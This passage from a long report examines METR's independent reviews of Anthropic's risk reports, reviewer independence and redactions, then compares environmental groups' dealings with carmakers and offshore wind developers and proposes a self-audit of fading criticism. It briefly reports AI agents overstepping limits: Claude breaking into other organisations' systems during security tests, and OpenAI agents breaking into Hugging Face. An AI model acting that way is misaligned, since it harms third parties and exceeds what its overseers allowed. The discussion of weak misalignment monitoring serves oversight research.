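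METR's best guess was that the overall risk had been low in July, as Anthropic claimed. But it based this mainly on the models not yet being capable enough to cause a catastrophe, and much less on Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. It called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would reveal a higher risk if one existed.

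This agreement should worry Anthropic's supporters more than the word "low" suggests. The reason METR relied on most will also weaken fastest, because models become more capable with every release. If Anthropic's methods can't detect a higher risk, Anthropic could call the risk low again in its next report after it has risen.

METR also saw material that Anthropic had withheld from the public. Examples in the internal version led Jurkovic and colleagues to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Readers of the public report can't examine those examples, but they now know that the missing text makes the company look worse.

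METR's review is easy to quote selectively, since supporters can repeat that METR agreed the risk was low and leave out "far from adequate", while critics can do the reverse. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz included both findings in a heading in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (2026), "METR Questions Risk Report Methodology But Affirms Risk is Low". An advocacy group that cites the review should also include both.

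### How Anthropic responded

Anthropic's first response was to allow the criticism, although its contract allowed the company to block it. It had also responded to an earlier review. In May, METR (2026) examined the February report's section on automated research, which covers the danger that models will do research themselves and speed up the arrival of more dangerous technology. Anthropic had surveyed its staff on how they used its models. METR objected that the sample was small, that the answer options were too coarse, and that the company had counted one missing answer as a "no". It wrote that from the report alone it "would likely disagree" that the risk was very low, but other evidence, including its own tests, persuaded it that the conclusion was right.

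METR then expected Anthropic to revise the public report, and wrote an updated review to match. It published both reviews and recommended the original. This was sensible, because if METR had replaced the first review with the second, the public would not have learned how weak the evidence was before an outsider looked at it.

Anthropic had already changed the terms for future reviews when the October review came out. Five days earlier, in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), the company said it had begun giving a METR team access similar to an employee's, to "close the gap" between what evaluators understand about its systems and what it understands itself. It also said that evaluators should own no shares in the company they assess. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), the team's six members have company equipment and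 desks in Anthropic's offices. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reports that Anthropic can no longer veto what they publish, though it can still demand some redactions.

The announcement deals with the two worst terms of the October review, the limited access and the veto. It doesn't address METR's criticisms of the risk report, and it can't be a reply to a review that METR had not yet published.

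Amodei has welcomed criticism in general. That month he replied to Nathan Calvin, who investigates AI companies, that something would be wrong if a company of Anthropic's size "didn't get harshly criticized basically every day". But Mowshowitz notes that Amodei also listed the company's extensive reports among its costly contributions to safety. METR had just explained why one of those reports should provide little reassurance.

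### Scoring METR's reviews

METR published its first work with the deeper access on 5 November. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) again agrees that the risk was low in July, but considers it plausible that Anthropic's models had crossed the company's own early-warning threshold by then. A companion study, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), covers how much AI was speeding up the company's research. The table gives scores for the November work and the October review.

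| Question | October review of misalignment | November work on automated research |
|---|---|---|
| Who picked the reviewer? | Anthropic (fail) | Anthropic (fail) |
| Who paid? | METR took no fee (pass) | METR took no fee, but used Anthropic's desks and equipment (mostly pass) |
| What could the reviewer see? | The internal risk report only (weak) | Extensive private data as well (pass) |
| Who could delete text? | Anthropic could delete anything and deleted nothing (fail on paper) | Anthropic could delete private information and deleted a great deal, which METR could disclose (partial) |
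| Did a negative verdict have to come out? | No, Anthropic had an unused veto (fail on paper) | Yes, Anthropic had no veto (pass) |

The October review was published intact, but its terms were poor. The November review had better terms, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative about the pace of research. Anthropic said it was removing "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". This is plausible, because a detailed account of how a leading company speeds up its research would be valuable to rivals. Reviewers who see more secrets reach better-informed conclusions, but they can often show the public less of the evidence.

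METR limited the damage by publishing a table showing which important evidence it could and could not discuss. Readers can see where the gaps are, but they have to trust METR's judgement about the hidden evidence. That judgement matters a good deal because much of that evidence, according to METR, had more than one plausible interpretation.

Ajeya Cotra of METR had warned against this kind of dependence. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), she argues that evaluators should publish as much of their evidence as they can, partly so that other scientists can tell a competent evaluator from a friendly one. She also thinks it is too early to talk of "verifying" AI companies' safety claims, because they are too vague for anyone to confirm or refute. In Gujarat, engineers kept the auditors honest by repeating their measurements. The nearest substitute for AI is published evidence,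 which is a weaker check when parts of it are redacted.

METR did badly on the question of who picks the reviewer, and one critic thinks this invalidates the whole exercise. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) answers "No." METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a shared research centre that hosts some of them. Gyges argues that financial auditors would have to withdraw over ties like these. Amodei had compared such evaluators to bank supervisors, but Anthropic can take back any power METR has, which a bank can't do to its supervisors.

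METR's record partly supports both sides. It has told the public that Anthropic miscounted a survey, relied on inadequate evidence and may have missed its own warning sign. A captured reviewer would probably have left out or softened these criticisms. Yet METR has accepted the company's overall conclusion every time, starting with its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). Anthropic may have been right each time. In Gujarat a second measurement could settle such a question, but nobody can measure the risk of a catastrophe that has not happened. A movement that relies on METR should therefore want a second reviewer, with different friends and offices, to examine the same files.

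A review can uncover problems before the reviewers have read anything, because the lab has to gather its records for them. In July Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts of security tests and disclosed three cases in which Claude had broken into other organisations' systems. In August, while assembling transcripts for METR, its staff found a set that the search had missed, which contained a fourth break-in. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the company then widened the search to 481 million transcripts and found no further cases as serious.

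### Reviewing a company that the government is attacking

Classified work is the most obvious gap. Anthropic could not see what the military typed into Claude, so a reviewer with an employee's access can't see it either. A reviewer would need security clearance and access to military systems, and the government that is fighting Anthropic controls both. It could refuse any reviewer, or admit only those it expected to be hostile to the company. A review of Anthropic should therefore state that it does not cover the military's use of Claude. Otherwise readers may assume the reviewers checked it and found nothing wrong.

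A lawsuit also makes a company more careful about what it shares. Under American law, a company that shows its lawyers' advice to outsiders can lose the right to keep that advice out of court. Its opponent in the lawsuit may be able to demand a reviewer's notes and drafts. Anthropic's lawyers would have good reasons to restrict access to anything connected with the case, and outsiders would struggle to tell this caution from concealment. Anthropic and the reviewers can reduce the problem by agreeing at the start that legal advice is off limits but other records are open to review. The reviewers can then report any refusal to share those records as a breach.

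The government might also use a finding in court. METR's finding would help it more than a complaint about a dropped safety promise, because the judges who upheld the second designation worried that Claude might stop working unexpectedly during an operation. A government lawyer could tell the judges that even the company's chosen reviewer can't confidently rule out that its models have aims of their own.

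That argument has limits. A court reviewing an official decision normally considers what officials knew when they made it, so a review from October can't justify a label from March, though it could support a new one. The finding is also as much about the state of the science as about one company. Cotra writes that no company's public claims cover all the important questions about losing control of AI. If the Pentagon replaced Claude with a rival's model, it would face much the same uncertainty. Reviewers can make this shared uncertainty harder to ignore by examining several companies, as METR did when it investigated the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face.

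A hostile government also makes it harder to decide who should pay reviewers. Anthropic suggested government funding as an alternative to paying evaluators itself, and it has signed a White House accord in which AI companies promised to work with outside evaluators. But federal money would give reviewers a reason to be harsh on a company the president has attacked. If several AI companies paid into a pool and independent trustees chose the reviewers, the reviewers wouldn't depend on either the government or Anthropic.

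METR went ahead with its review despite the lawsuit. It published its assessment, "far from adequate", one week after Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear its case and six days before the company filed to sell shares to the public.

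## What environmental groups did when a government attacked their corporate allies

The first Trump administration investigated four carmakers in 2019 after they promised California cleaner cars. The second has spent almost two years trying to stop offshore wind farms. Environmental groups backed the companies in both disputes, and they could hold the carmakers to existing emission standards and one wind developer to a written agreement on protecting whales.

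### The carmakers' deal with California

Federal law has long let California set stricter car emission standards than the rest of the country. By July 2019 the federal government was preparing to weaken the Obama-era national standards. Ford, Honda, Volkswagen and BMW, which together accounted for about 30% of US car sales, wanted to build one fleet for all 50 states. According to CBS News (2019), they approached California with a proposal.

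Under the deal, efficiency would improve by 3.7% a year, as ThinkProgress reported, compared with 4.7% under the Obama rule. The state's regulator, in California Air Resources Board's *California and major automakers reach groundbreaking framework agreement on clean emission standards*, said this would cut greenhouse gases as much in five years as the original standards would have in four. The annual rates are consistent with that:

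Obama standards over four years: 1.047⁴ = 1.202, a gain of 20.2%

California deal over five years: 1.037⁵ = 1.199, a gain of 19.9%

The federal rollback, which Shepardson (2020) says the administration completed the following March, required 1.5% a year, or 7.7% over five years.

Environmental groups disagreed about how good the deal was. The Sierra Club praised it and accused the administration of a "total abdication of duties". Dan Becker, who directed the Safe Climate Campaign, said the deal could deliver less than half of the emission cuts in the Obama rules, according to the World Economic Forum's *Four major car companies have joined California in tightening emissions* (2019). Becker blamed loopholes. The calculation above can't show whether he was right, because it uses the annual rates, which don't account for loopholes.

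The Union of Concerned Scientists (UCS) both supported and criticised the deal in one short statement, *California Strikes Deal with Four Automakers* (2019). UCS vehicles analyst Dave Cooke called the deal "a positive step forward" from the proposed rollback and urged other carmakers to join. He also said the deal did "not provide the same consumer and pollution benefits as existing standards" and asked for stronger national action. Cooke judged the deal as a whole and didn't discuss what each company sold, such as Ford's large pickup trucks.

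### The antitrust inquiry

A month after the announcement, the Justice Department opened an inquiry into whether the carmakers had broken competition law by making the deal together. Fortune (2019) reported in September that Ford and Honda confirmed receiving letters about it. The Department of Transportation and the Environmental Protection Agency also warned that the deal appeared to violate federal law. Prosecutors later sent all four companies civil subpoenas about how they had reached the agreement, according to Competition Policy International.

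The department dropped the inquiry in February 2020 without taking any action. The Truth About Cars' *Gas War* (2020) observed that the inquiry had looked like retaliation. None of the four companies gave up the deal. That August, they and a fifth carmaker signed final agreements of about 50 pages, running through 2026.

The Center for Biological Diversity, a conservation group that often goes to court, responded to the final version much as UCS had responded to the first. One of its lawyers, Katherine Hoff, called it "a positive interim step" in The Hill's *California finalizes fuel efficiency deal with five automakers, undercutting Trump*. Hoff wanted California to require every new car to be zero-emission by 2030.

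All of these criticisms came either before the inquiry opened or after it closed. They show that groups would criticise a deal they supported while a hostile government was trying to weaken the rules, but not whether they kept criticising it while prosecutors were investigating the companies. One search found no Environmental Defense Fund release on the inquiry, which is far too little to conclude that the group kept quiet. The Human Rights Campaign refused Disney's money before Florida retaliated, so that case doesn't answer the question either.

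But the groups had little reason to hold back criticism. Prosecutors suspected the carmakers of colluding to promise more than the administration wanted, so a complaint that they had promised too little would not have helped the case against them.

It is also hard to attribute UCS's candour to any safeguard. The Obama standards gave critics a benchmark that the carmakers couldn't change, which made the deal's weakness easy to point out. But the Sierra Club had the same benchmark and praised the deal. For decades UCS had criticised industries it partly agreed with, and it may simply have done so again.

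### The campaign against offshore wind

The government's attack on offshore wind has lasted much longer. It began the day President Trump took office in January 2025. One early target was Revolution Wind, a 704-megawatt project off Rhode Island, where officials stopped work that August. On 22 December the Interior Department ordered a 90-day pause on Revolution Wind and four other East Coast projects: Vineyard Wind 1, Sunrise Wind, Empire Wind 1 and Coastal Virginia Offshore Wind. According to Saving Seafood (2026), the department relied on a classified Pentagon report about security risks.

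The developers of all five projects sued, and work resumed on all five. In March 2026 the government let the deadline pass for appealing the court order that protected Revolution Wind. Storrow and Brugger (2026), in *DOJ declines to appeal injunction favoring Revolution Wind*, suggest it did so because an appeal would have endangered talks in Congress on faster permits for infrastructure. Separately, a group of states defeated a blanket freeze on new wind approvals. According to the Massachusetts Attorney General's Office, the court agreed that federal agencies had given no reasoned explanation for the freeze, and the government's appeal ended in June.

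Officials have had more success with a quieter method, which is to ask a court to send a project's approval back to the agency that granted it for reconsideration. A judge had allowed this for SouthCoast Wind, near Massachusetts, by December 2025, and a court allowed it for Atlantic Shores in August 2026 (Zhang, 2026, *Trump admin to reconsider permits for Atlantic Shores wind project*). On 9 October the Justice Department made the same request about Revolution Wind, which had been producing power since March. That month it also asked judges to revoke the approvals of two larger projects, Maryland Offshore Wind and New England Wind (DiGangi, 2026, *DOJ moves to revoke offshore wind permits, potentially threatening Senate permitting bill*).

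A wind farm can therefore overcome every stop-work order and still risk losing its approval. Canary Media's *A third major US offshore wind farm is now fully operational* describes Revolution Wind as running at full capacity, but its permit is back in court.

The government has also paid developers to leave. Natter and Chediak (2026), in *Trump Renews Battle to Upend Offshore Wind Farms in the US*, put these settlements at $4 billion.

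### Who stood by the developers

The National Wildlife Federation and the Conservation Law Foundation, two of the groups that had negotiated with Vineyard Wind over whales, defended the industry. When all five paused projects had resumed, the National Wildlife Federation welcomed the news and said the country needed offshore wind for affordable power and for wildlife. After moving against New England Wind, the government argued that agencies have "inherent authority to reconsider past decisions". Kate Sinding Daly of the Conservation Law Foundation disputed this (WBUR, 2025).

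Supporters also defended the jobs. Progressive Charlestown (2025) printed a statement demanding that the government withdraw its filing against SouthCoast Wind, saying the filing put "good union jobs in New England" at risk. Building workers have a simpler stake in a wind farm than environmental groups do, because they lose work as soon as construction stops. Their unions are therefore dependable allies for a developer, but they have little reason to ask for a delay when whales are nearby.

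The buyouts were more awkward for the environmental groups because some of the companies they had been defending agreed to invest in fossil fuels. The French oil company TotalEnergies had to put $928 million into a gas export plant in Texas, oil in the Gulf and shale gas, according to the National Wildlife Federation (2026). The government would then repay the same amount for two offshore wind leases. A month later, the owners of two more projects, Bluepoint Wind and Golden State Wind, accepted similar terms worth up to $885 million.

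In the National Wildlife Federation's April statement (2026), Amber Hewett, who leads its offshore wind work, blamed the government for "forcing the hands of developers" so that they would give up wind and invest in fossil fuels. This may be fair to the developers, since a lease is worth little if the government won't let anyone build on it. But nobody forced TotalEnergies to accept a deal that refunded the cost of its leases in return for investing in its main business. Other developers stayed and went to court. A group that wanted to remain a critical overseer could have condemned the government's offer and still asked each company that accepted it why it took the money.

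### The whale agreement at Vineyard Wind

On 22 January 2019, six years before the attack began, the Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), the National Wildlife Federation and the Conservation Law Foundation signed an agreement with Vineyard Wind that set out their demands. The company planned to build wind turbines off Massachusetts. The North Atlantic right whale, one of the world's most endangered large whales, passes through the area. Workers anchor a turbine by hammering a steel pile into the seabed, and the noise can disturb whales or damage their hearing.

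The text, published as Conservation Law Foundation's *Vineyard Wind* (2019), barred the company from driving piles between January and April, when right whales are most likely to be in the area. In November, December and early May, the company had to watch and listen for whales within 10 kilometres and, with exceptions, stop if it detected one. Between mid-May and October, the distance fell to one kilometre. The company would aim to cut the noise by 12 decibels, which reduces the sound pressure to about a quarter. Most of its vessels would slow to 10 knots in winter and spring.

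The agreement paid the groups nothing and had no gag clause like the one in the California nursing home contracts, but it gave them few ways to enforce its terms. A group that suspected a breach could send a written notice and ask for talks. If those failed, it could withdraw, but it would then lose the promises it was trying to enforce. Vineyard Wind had to report whale sightings to the federal fisheries agency or the Coast Guard, not to the groups. The company's lead engineer would also judge whether it was feasible to stop hammering a pile that was already partly in the ground.

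The groups had their real leverage earlier, while the company still needed its permits. That month, in comments to Massachusetts officials published by Mass Audubon (2019), supporters praised the "landmark agreement" and said it went beyond what governments required. Such praise is useful to an applicant, and in return Vineyard Wind had promised to propose the same protections to regulators and to follow them even if the regulators didn't require them.

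In January 2022, once the project had its approvals, the four parties decided that the permits would govern whale protection from then on. The agreement therefore no longer applied when Vineyard Wind began pile driving in 2023, the year it installed its first 47 turbine foundations. The five-year term would have ended in January 2024 anyway, before the company installed the last 15.

The groups may have lost little by this. The fisheries agency set out the rules for those last foundations in the National Marine Fisheries Service's *Takes of Marine Mammals Incidental to Specified Activities* (2024), and on several points they were stricter than the agreement:

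| Measure | 2019 agreement | 2024 permit |
|---|---|---|
| Trained observers | At least four, two on duty at a time | At least nine |
| Distance that triggers a delay in November and December | 10 km, by sight or sound | 10 km by sound, any distance by sight |
| Restarting after a whale appears in those months | When the lead observer confirms that it has left | After a further survey by boat, or the next day if there are three or more whales |
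| Winter | No pile driving from January to April | No pile driving after 31 December |

The agreement may have helped shape these rules, since it obliged the company to propose the agreed terms. The agency also had its own legal duty to protect the whales and a season of experience at the site, so nobody can say how much the groups added. NRDC's *Vineyard Wind, Conservation Groups Reach Historic Agreement to Protect Right Whales* had presented the deal as a model. The same three groups signed another agreement in June 2022 with the developers of South Fork Wind, according to Brooklyn Eagle's *Wind farm, environmentalists agree on ways to protect whales* (2022).

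### Whether the groups enforced it

The three groups had at least one occasion to enforce the agreement. During the 2023 building season, the fisheries agency raised concerns "in a few instances" about how Vineyard Wind was carrying out required measures, and worked with the company to address them. Two searches found no enforcement step by any of the groups. This is weak evidence that they did nothing, because the agreement's procedure consisted of letters and conversations that outsiders would not normally see. The permits had also taken over from the agreement by then.

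The most visible pressure over whales came from people who opposed the project. When the agency invited comments on the 2024 permit, it received 87 letters. Its list of the organisations that commented, which may be incomplete, includes the Save Right Whales Coalition and the Nantucket group ACK Residents Against Turbines, but none of the three signatories. The Nantucket group, now called ACK For Whales, also argued in court that federal agencies had underestimated the danger to right whales. Nantucket Current's *Federal Court Rejects Nantucket Group's Appeal Of Vineyard Wind Project* reports that an appeals court rejected the claim and found that the agencies had followed the law.

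If the signatories did hold back in 2023 and 2024, it can't have been for fear of helping a hostile government, because the Biden administration supported offshore wind. They more likely trusted the regulator to do the job. They had also staked some of their reputation on the agreement by calling it historic.

The agreement covered only whales. When a turbine blade at Vineyard Wind broke in July 2024 and debris washed up on Nantucket, it gave the groups no right to see the company's inspection records or demand a halt. A group that wants to examine an ally after an unexpected failure needs to have secured a general right to information beforehand.

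### The charge that developers' money bought silence

The Save Right Whales Coalition, an alliance opposed to the wind farms, offered a less flattering explanation in April 2022, when it published *Conflicts of Interest* (2022), a list of environmental and marine organisations that had taken money from the wind industry. *Wind energy or whales?* (2022), a guest column in The New Lede from the coalition's side, counted 36 examples worth nearly $4.3 million in total, an average of about $120,000 each. Some of the money came through foundations that wind companies had supported. The column also objected to alliances, such as New England for Offshore Wind, in which environmental groups and developers campaign together.

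According to The New Bedford Light, the list includes the Woods Hole Oceanographic Institution, the New England Aquarium and the Environmental League of Massachusetts. Woods Hole received $500,000 in 2018 through the Revolution Wind project. The institution told the Daily Caller News Foundation, a conservative news outlet, that this was "a contract for research, not a donation", and that the research was meant to improve ways of detecting right whales.

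The distinction is real, because a contract pays for specified work whose results others can check. But the conflict remains, since a laboratory may hope for another contract. The strongest protection would be a contractual right to publish the results, whatever they are.

The coalition's evidence is weak in a different way, because a list of payments shows only that organisations received money, not that any of them altered a finding or dropped a complaint. Bertrand and colleagues had to follow the same pairs of companies and nonprofits for years to find even a small change in what nonprofits said. Many of these organisations may have favoured wind power before any developer paid them, as the Sierra Club had favoured gas over coal.

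In *Fossil Fuel Interests and Dark Money Donors Are Behind Opposition*, the Conservation Law Foundation countered by accusing wealthy donors and think tanks of financing the campaign against wind, though it accepted that many local opponents are sincere. The charge may well be true, and readers should know who pays for a campaign. But the campaign's funding has no bearing on whether Woods Hole or the aquarium has a conflict of interest.

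### When a fair criticism would help the government

The groups that backed the carmakers could criticise the deal without much risk, but criticising the wind farms carries a real one. In its filing against New England Wind, the government argued that the original approval "may have" failed to account for all the project's impacts. After Nantucket asked a court to throw out SouthCoast Wind's approval, the government told the court that it wanted to reconsider that approval too. If the NRDC now published evidence that a wind farm was breaking its rules on protecting whales, government lawyers could use it to attack the permit.

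METR's finding on misalignment posed a similar risk to Anthropic. But complaints that the company had dropped its promise to pause training were as safe as the complaints about the carmakers.

A group can reduce the risk by reporting the breach, calling on the fisheries agency to enforce the permit, and saying in the same document that the breach is no reason to withdraw the approval. Government lawyers could still quote the finding, but the developer's lawyers could respond by quoting the group's support for the approval. The group might instead raise the problem privately, as the Vineyard Wind agreement allowed. That keeps the evidence from the government for a while, but also from the public, and a developer that knows its critics are afraid to publish has less reason to fix anything.

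## Check whether criticism has faded: the record on Anthropic in 2026

Outsiders can't tell whether the groups behind the Vineyard Wind agreement held back criticism, because they see only what the groups published. The groups could find out from their own files, and any group that backs a company can run the same kind of audit. It is worth doing even when nobody feels pressured, because staff may not notice that they have stopped raising certain subjects.

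### How a group can audit itself

The group first lists everything it said in public about the company in the year before the alliance and the year after it began, including newsletters, testimony and remarks to reporters as well as formal reports. It does the same for the company's main rivals. It should finish both lists before anyone judges the items, so that nobody can leave out an awkward one.

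Someone then removes the dates and replaces the companies' names with letters. Two people who wrote none of the items read them independently and record each item's subject, whether it criticises the company, and how far the criticism goes. They treat noting a weakness as milder than asking for a change, which is milder than telling readers not to trust the company. Software would be quicker, but programs like the one Dzhengiz and colleagues used on press releases only count positive and negative words. The readers will sometimes identify a company anyway, since anyone who follows AI will recognise one that refused the Pentagon. If the two readers often disagree, the group should not rely much on the totals.

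The audit should look at subjects as closely as tone, because a group that supports Anthropic in court will write more about the court case. Suppose it published 40 items a year, 12 of them critical, and then adds 20 supportive items about the lawsuit. The critical share falls from 30% to 20%, although the group criticises the company as often as before. The audit should therefore report the number of critical items as well as the percentage, and count separately the subjects on which the group never promised support.

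None of this catches a report that the group decided not to publish, so the group also needs a log of drafts. Whenever someone softens or drops a criticism of the ally, the editor records the original wording, who asked for the change, the reason, and a date for looking at it again. Many reasons will be good ones, such as a factual error. If "bad timing" keeps appearing as the reason, the board has a problem to deal with. A board member who doesn't raise money should read the log. The log will still miss ideas that nobody wrote down, so the group should also survey its staff anonymously about what they have decided not to propose.

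### A fall from 12 critical items to 5

In this invented example, a group published 40 items about its ally in each year, and the same number about rivals.

| | Year before | Year after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Items critical of the ally | 12 of 40 (30%) | 5 of 40 (12.5%) | −17.5 points |
| Items critical of rivals | 14 of 40 (35%) | 13 of 40 (32.5%) | −2.5 points |

Criticism of the ally fell by more than half, but small numbers vary a good deal by chance. A standard method called Fisher's exact test shows how much. Assume that the group's attitude never changed, so that each of the 17 critical items was equally likely to fall in either year. The probability that exactly k of them fall in the second year is:

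P(k) = C(40, k) × C(40, 17 − k) ÷ C(80, 17)

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items out of n. The group wants the probability of a result at least as low as the one it got, so it adds the values for 5, 4, 3, 2, 1 and 0:

P(5 or fewer) = 3.62% + 1.08% + 0.23% + 0.03% + almost nothing = 4.97%

Chance alone would therefore produce a fall this large about one time in 20. That figure is right if the group set out to look only for a fall. If it was equally interested in a rise, it should also count rises of the same size, which doubles the probability to about one in 10.

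The result could also change with a single judgment. If the readers had counted 6 of the 40 second-year items as critical instead of 5, the probability of so large a fall by chance would rise from 5% to 9%. A small group with few items to count would learn almost nothing from the test, because chance would produce a fall from 3 critical items in 10 to 1 in 10 29% of the time. If the number of items doubled and the percentages stayed the same, with a fall from 24 of 80 to 10 of 80, the probability would drop below 1%. The test also treats every item as a separate decision, although five posts about one policy change are closer to a single decision.

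Even a very low probability wouldn't explain the fall. The ally may have behaved better in the second year and deserved less criticism. The figures for rivals rule out one innocent explanation, that the group lost interest in criticising companies generally. To check the others, the board can list the times the ally gave the group something to criticise, such as a broken promise or a poor report, and count how many the group criticised. I would trust that list more than the percentages, because it compares what the group said with what the company did.

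### What Anthropic's critics published from February to October

Version 3 of the RSP came out on the day of Hegseth's ultimatum, which gave every safety group something to criticise just when criticism felt most awkward. By December 2025, *What could be more topical on the EAF*, a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, already included accusations that Anthropic had lobbied to weaken safety rules in the European Union, California and New York, and had quietly weakened its own policy.

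In March, the Center for AI Safety covered the Pentagon's action and Anthropic's dropped commitment one after the other in its newsletter. It wrote that Anthropic had "repeatedly removed safety commitments", and connected this with the company's growing consumer business, which was gaining over a million users a day. It applied the same standard to rivals, noting that neither OpenAI nor Google DeepMind had a robust commitment against releasing AI it judged highly dangerous. It criticised the government just as directly, pointing out that the Chinese company DeepSeek had faced no such designation. The issue shows no sign of softening. If anything, the Center overstated its case by describing the old policy as a promise "to never release catastrophically harmful AI", because that policy let Anthropic lower its safeguards if a competitor pressed ahead without similar ones.

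That clause is important in the post on GovAI's research blog by Sophie Williams and Jonas Freund, who changed their minds about version 3. (According to the blog, posts represent their writers' views, so GovAI itself did not change its position.) Their first reaction was "rather negative", mainly because dropping the pause commitment made Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks. They grew more positive as they studied the policy, and came to prefer that Anthropic drop the commitment and explain why. The alternatives, as they saw them, were to keep the commitment and pause, which would mean falling behind, or to keep it and use the escape clause, which would tempt Anthropic to argue that its own models added little risk.

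An audit should look for critics who become friendlier while a government is attacking the company, and Williams and Freund fit that pattern. But they published their first view along with their second, and gave reasons that readers can check. They still complained that Anthropic was "grading its own homework" and could have promised a minimum level of staff or spending for its safety goals. They also argued that it should have campaigned harder for regulation if collective action was the real problem. A group could test such a change of mind by asking whether the same reasons would have persuaded it if OpenAI had dropped the promise.

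Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, dated 1 April, was much harsher. Mowshowitz thanked Anthropic for admitting that it would not keep its promises, but insisted that the company had broken them and that people had relied on them. The post collects evidence of how firm the promises had sounded. Oliver Habryka, a long-standing critic of the company, recalled more than a dozen occasions when employees said the policy bound Anthropic. One employee, Evan Hubinger, had told a sceptic that the conditions for a pause were "very clear" and called such doubts "exceedingly lazy takes". Another, Drake Thomas, now conceded that how the company had presented the commitments showed "pretty poor judgement and merits criticism", though Thomas thought the new policy better than the old one.

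In the same post Mowshowitz gave Anthropic "meaningful points" for standing up to the Pentagon, but qualified that credit. A stand a company takes now is better evidence than a promise to take one later. Mowshowitz also promised to admit the mistake in public if Anthropic ever paused for a long time even though this seriously hurt the company. Few critics say in advance what would change their minds, and a group could usefully include such a statement in its audit.

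Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, an independent research group, is a useful comparison because Khlaaf had little goodwill towards Anthropic to begin with. In *AI company Anthropic amends core safety principle amid growing competition in sector*, an article on the institute's website, Khlaaf says the company was dropping a "veneer of safety" and that its policy had always neglected ordinary harms in favour of possible catastrophes. Khlaaf wanted a different policy, whereas Mowshowitz wanted Anthropic to answer for abandoning the one it had. Both were blunt, so sympathy for the company's stand against the Pentagon had not made Mowshowitz noticeably gentler than Khlaaf, who lacked that sympathy.

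The government acted against Anthropic again in June, restricting the company's new Fable 5 model days after its release. The Center for AI Safety's *AISN #75* covered both the restriction and Anthropic's call for an "option to slow or temporarily pause frontier AI development". In October METR found the company's evidence on misalignment inadequate. At the end of that month Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI #192*, still called Anthropic "a frustrating company" whose actions often seemed to conflict.

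The critics who spoke up in spring were still criticising Anthropic in autumn. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because it covers only people whose criticism was easy to find and would miss any group that went quiet in March. A fair study would start with every group that criticised Anthropic in 2025 and check what each published about version 3.

Critics can also be disproportionately hard on Anthropic. A reader who replied to Mowshowitz's April post was distressed that the community punished Anthropic for breaking safety promises more than it punished OpenAI "for laughing at the idea of safety". Some of that is reasonable, since only a company that makes promises can break them. But if critics treat breaking a promise as worse than never making one, companies will learn not to make them. A group that includes rivals in its audit would see whether it has this problem.

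### "Anthropic is not a safe AI company"

On 18 November, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the harshest collective criticism of the year appeared on a website called *The MisAnthropic Statement*. The three-sentence statement says Anthropic warns that recursively self-improving AI (AI that builds better AI) could concentrate power and escape human control, "yet races to build it first". It accuses the company of using "safety branding to court investors, employees, and the public" while it "quietly weakened its safety pledges and lobbied for self-serving regulation". It concludes that "Anthropic is not a safe AI company" and urges people to reject its "reckless attempt to amass power in the name of the greater good".

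The signers had little else in common. They included the psychologist Steven Pinker, the economist Oliver Hart, the computer scientist Judea Pearl, the law professors Laurence Tribe and Lawrence Lessig, and three winners of the Fields Medal in mathematics. Nate Soares of MIRI, Holly Elmore of PauseAI US, and the researchers Stephen Casper and David Krueger signed, and so did Guillaume Verdon, who founded a movement to build AI as fast as possible. The Swiss news site Watson counted about 430 signers by the evening of 19 November (Frank, 2026, *Pünktlich zum Börsenstart*), and there were more than 1,000 by 24 November.

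Two of the signers, Max Tegmark and Anthony Aguirre, lead the Future of Life Institute. They condemned Anthropic even though the institute's index had given it the best grade of any company four months earlier. Other signers had commercial interests. Igor Babuschkin co-founded xAI and now runs another AI company, and Thomas Wolf co-founded Hugging Face, which distributes models that compete with Anthropic's.

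The Center for AI Safety was not entirely clear about its role in the statement. Its press release, *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026), says that it "joined a rare coalition" in signing. Six days later, Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) wrote in *AISN #86* that the centre had led the statement, and the website's contact addresses belong to the centre. A group that accuses a company of misleading branding should name the organiser in the first announcement.

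*‘Not a safe AI company’: MisAnthropic Statement targets Anthropic* (Constantin, 2026) sets out the centre's supporting charges that Anthropic warned about self-improving AI while presenting it to investors as a core advantage, dropped its unilateral commitments to pause, and lobbied to weaken AI safety bills.

The charge about the pause commitment is well founded, but "quietly" poorly describes what happened in February. Anthropic published the new policy with its reasons, and two of its critics thanked or praised it for being open. The word better fits the accusations about earlier revisions.

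The charge of "self-serving regulation" is more ambiguous. The centre means that Anthropic lobbied against strong safety laws, but someone who wants no safety laws at all could take it to mean that Anthropic seeks rules that would shut out its competitors. Alexander (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, had attacked that second idea a month earlier, pointing out that company leaders gave the same warnings before they had companies and that academics with nothing to sell were just as worried. In a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, over half saw at least a 10% chance that AI would cause human extinction or something similarly bad. This is a good reply to the accelerationists' version of the charge, but it doesn't address the centre's. The vague wording probably helped people with opposite views sign the same sentence, but it leaves readers unsure what Anthropic did wrong.

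Safety researchers have argued all year about whether Anthropic is reckless to race. Habryka thought the company should stop scaling up and campaign for a pause. The researcher known as davidad thought a negotiated slowdown was no longer plausible, and that in 2026 "racing is the right move" even for someone who cares only about a good outcome. If davidad is right, a company can warn about the race and take part in it without hypocrisy. The statement relies on the opposite view but gives no argument for it.

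Anthropic's defence was general and didn't address the charges about lobbying or the pause commitment. In *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026), a spokesperson told Fortune that the company had tried to create "a race to the top on safety" and to show that careful development could succeed commercially. Anthropic could have pointed to its June proposal for an option to slow down. The proposal is some evidence that it would prefer a slower race, though proposing one is much easier than pausing.

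### Why some safety researchers did not sign

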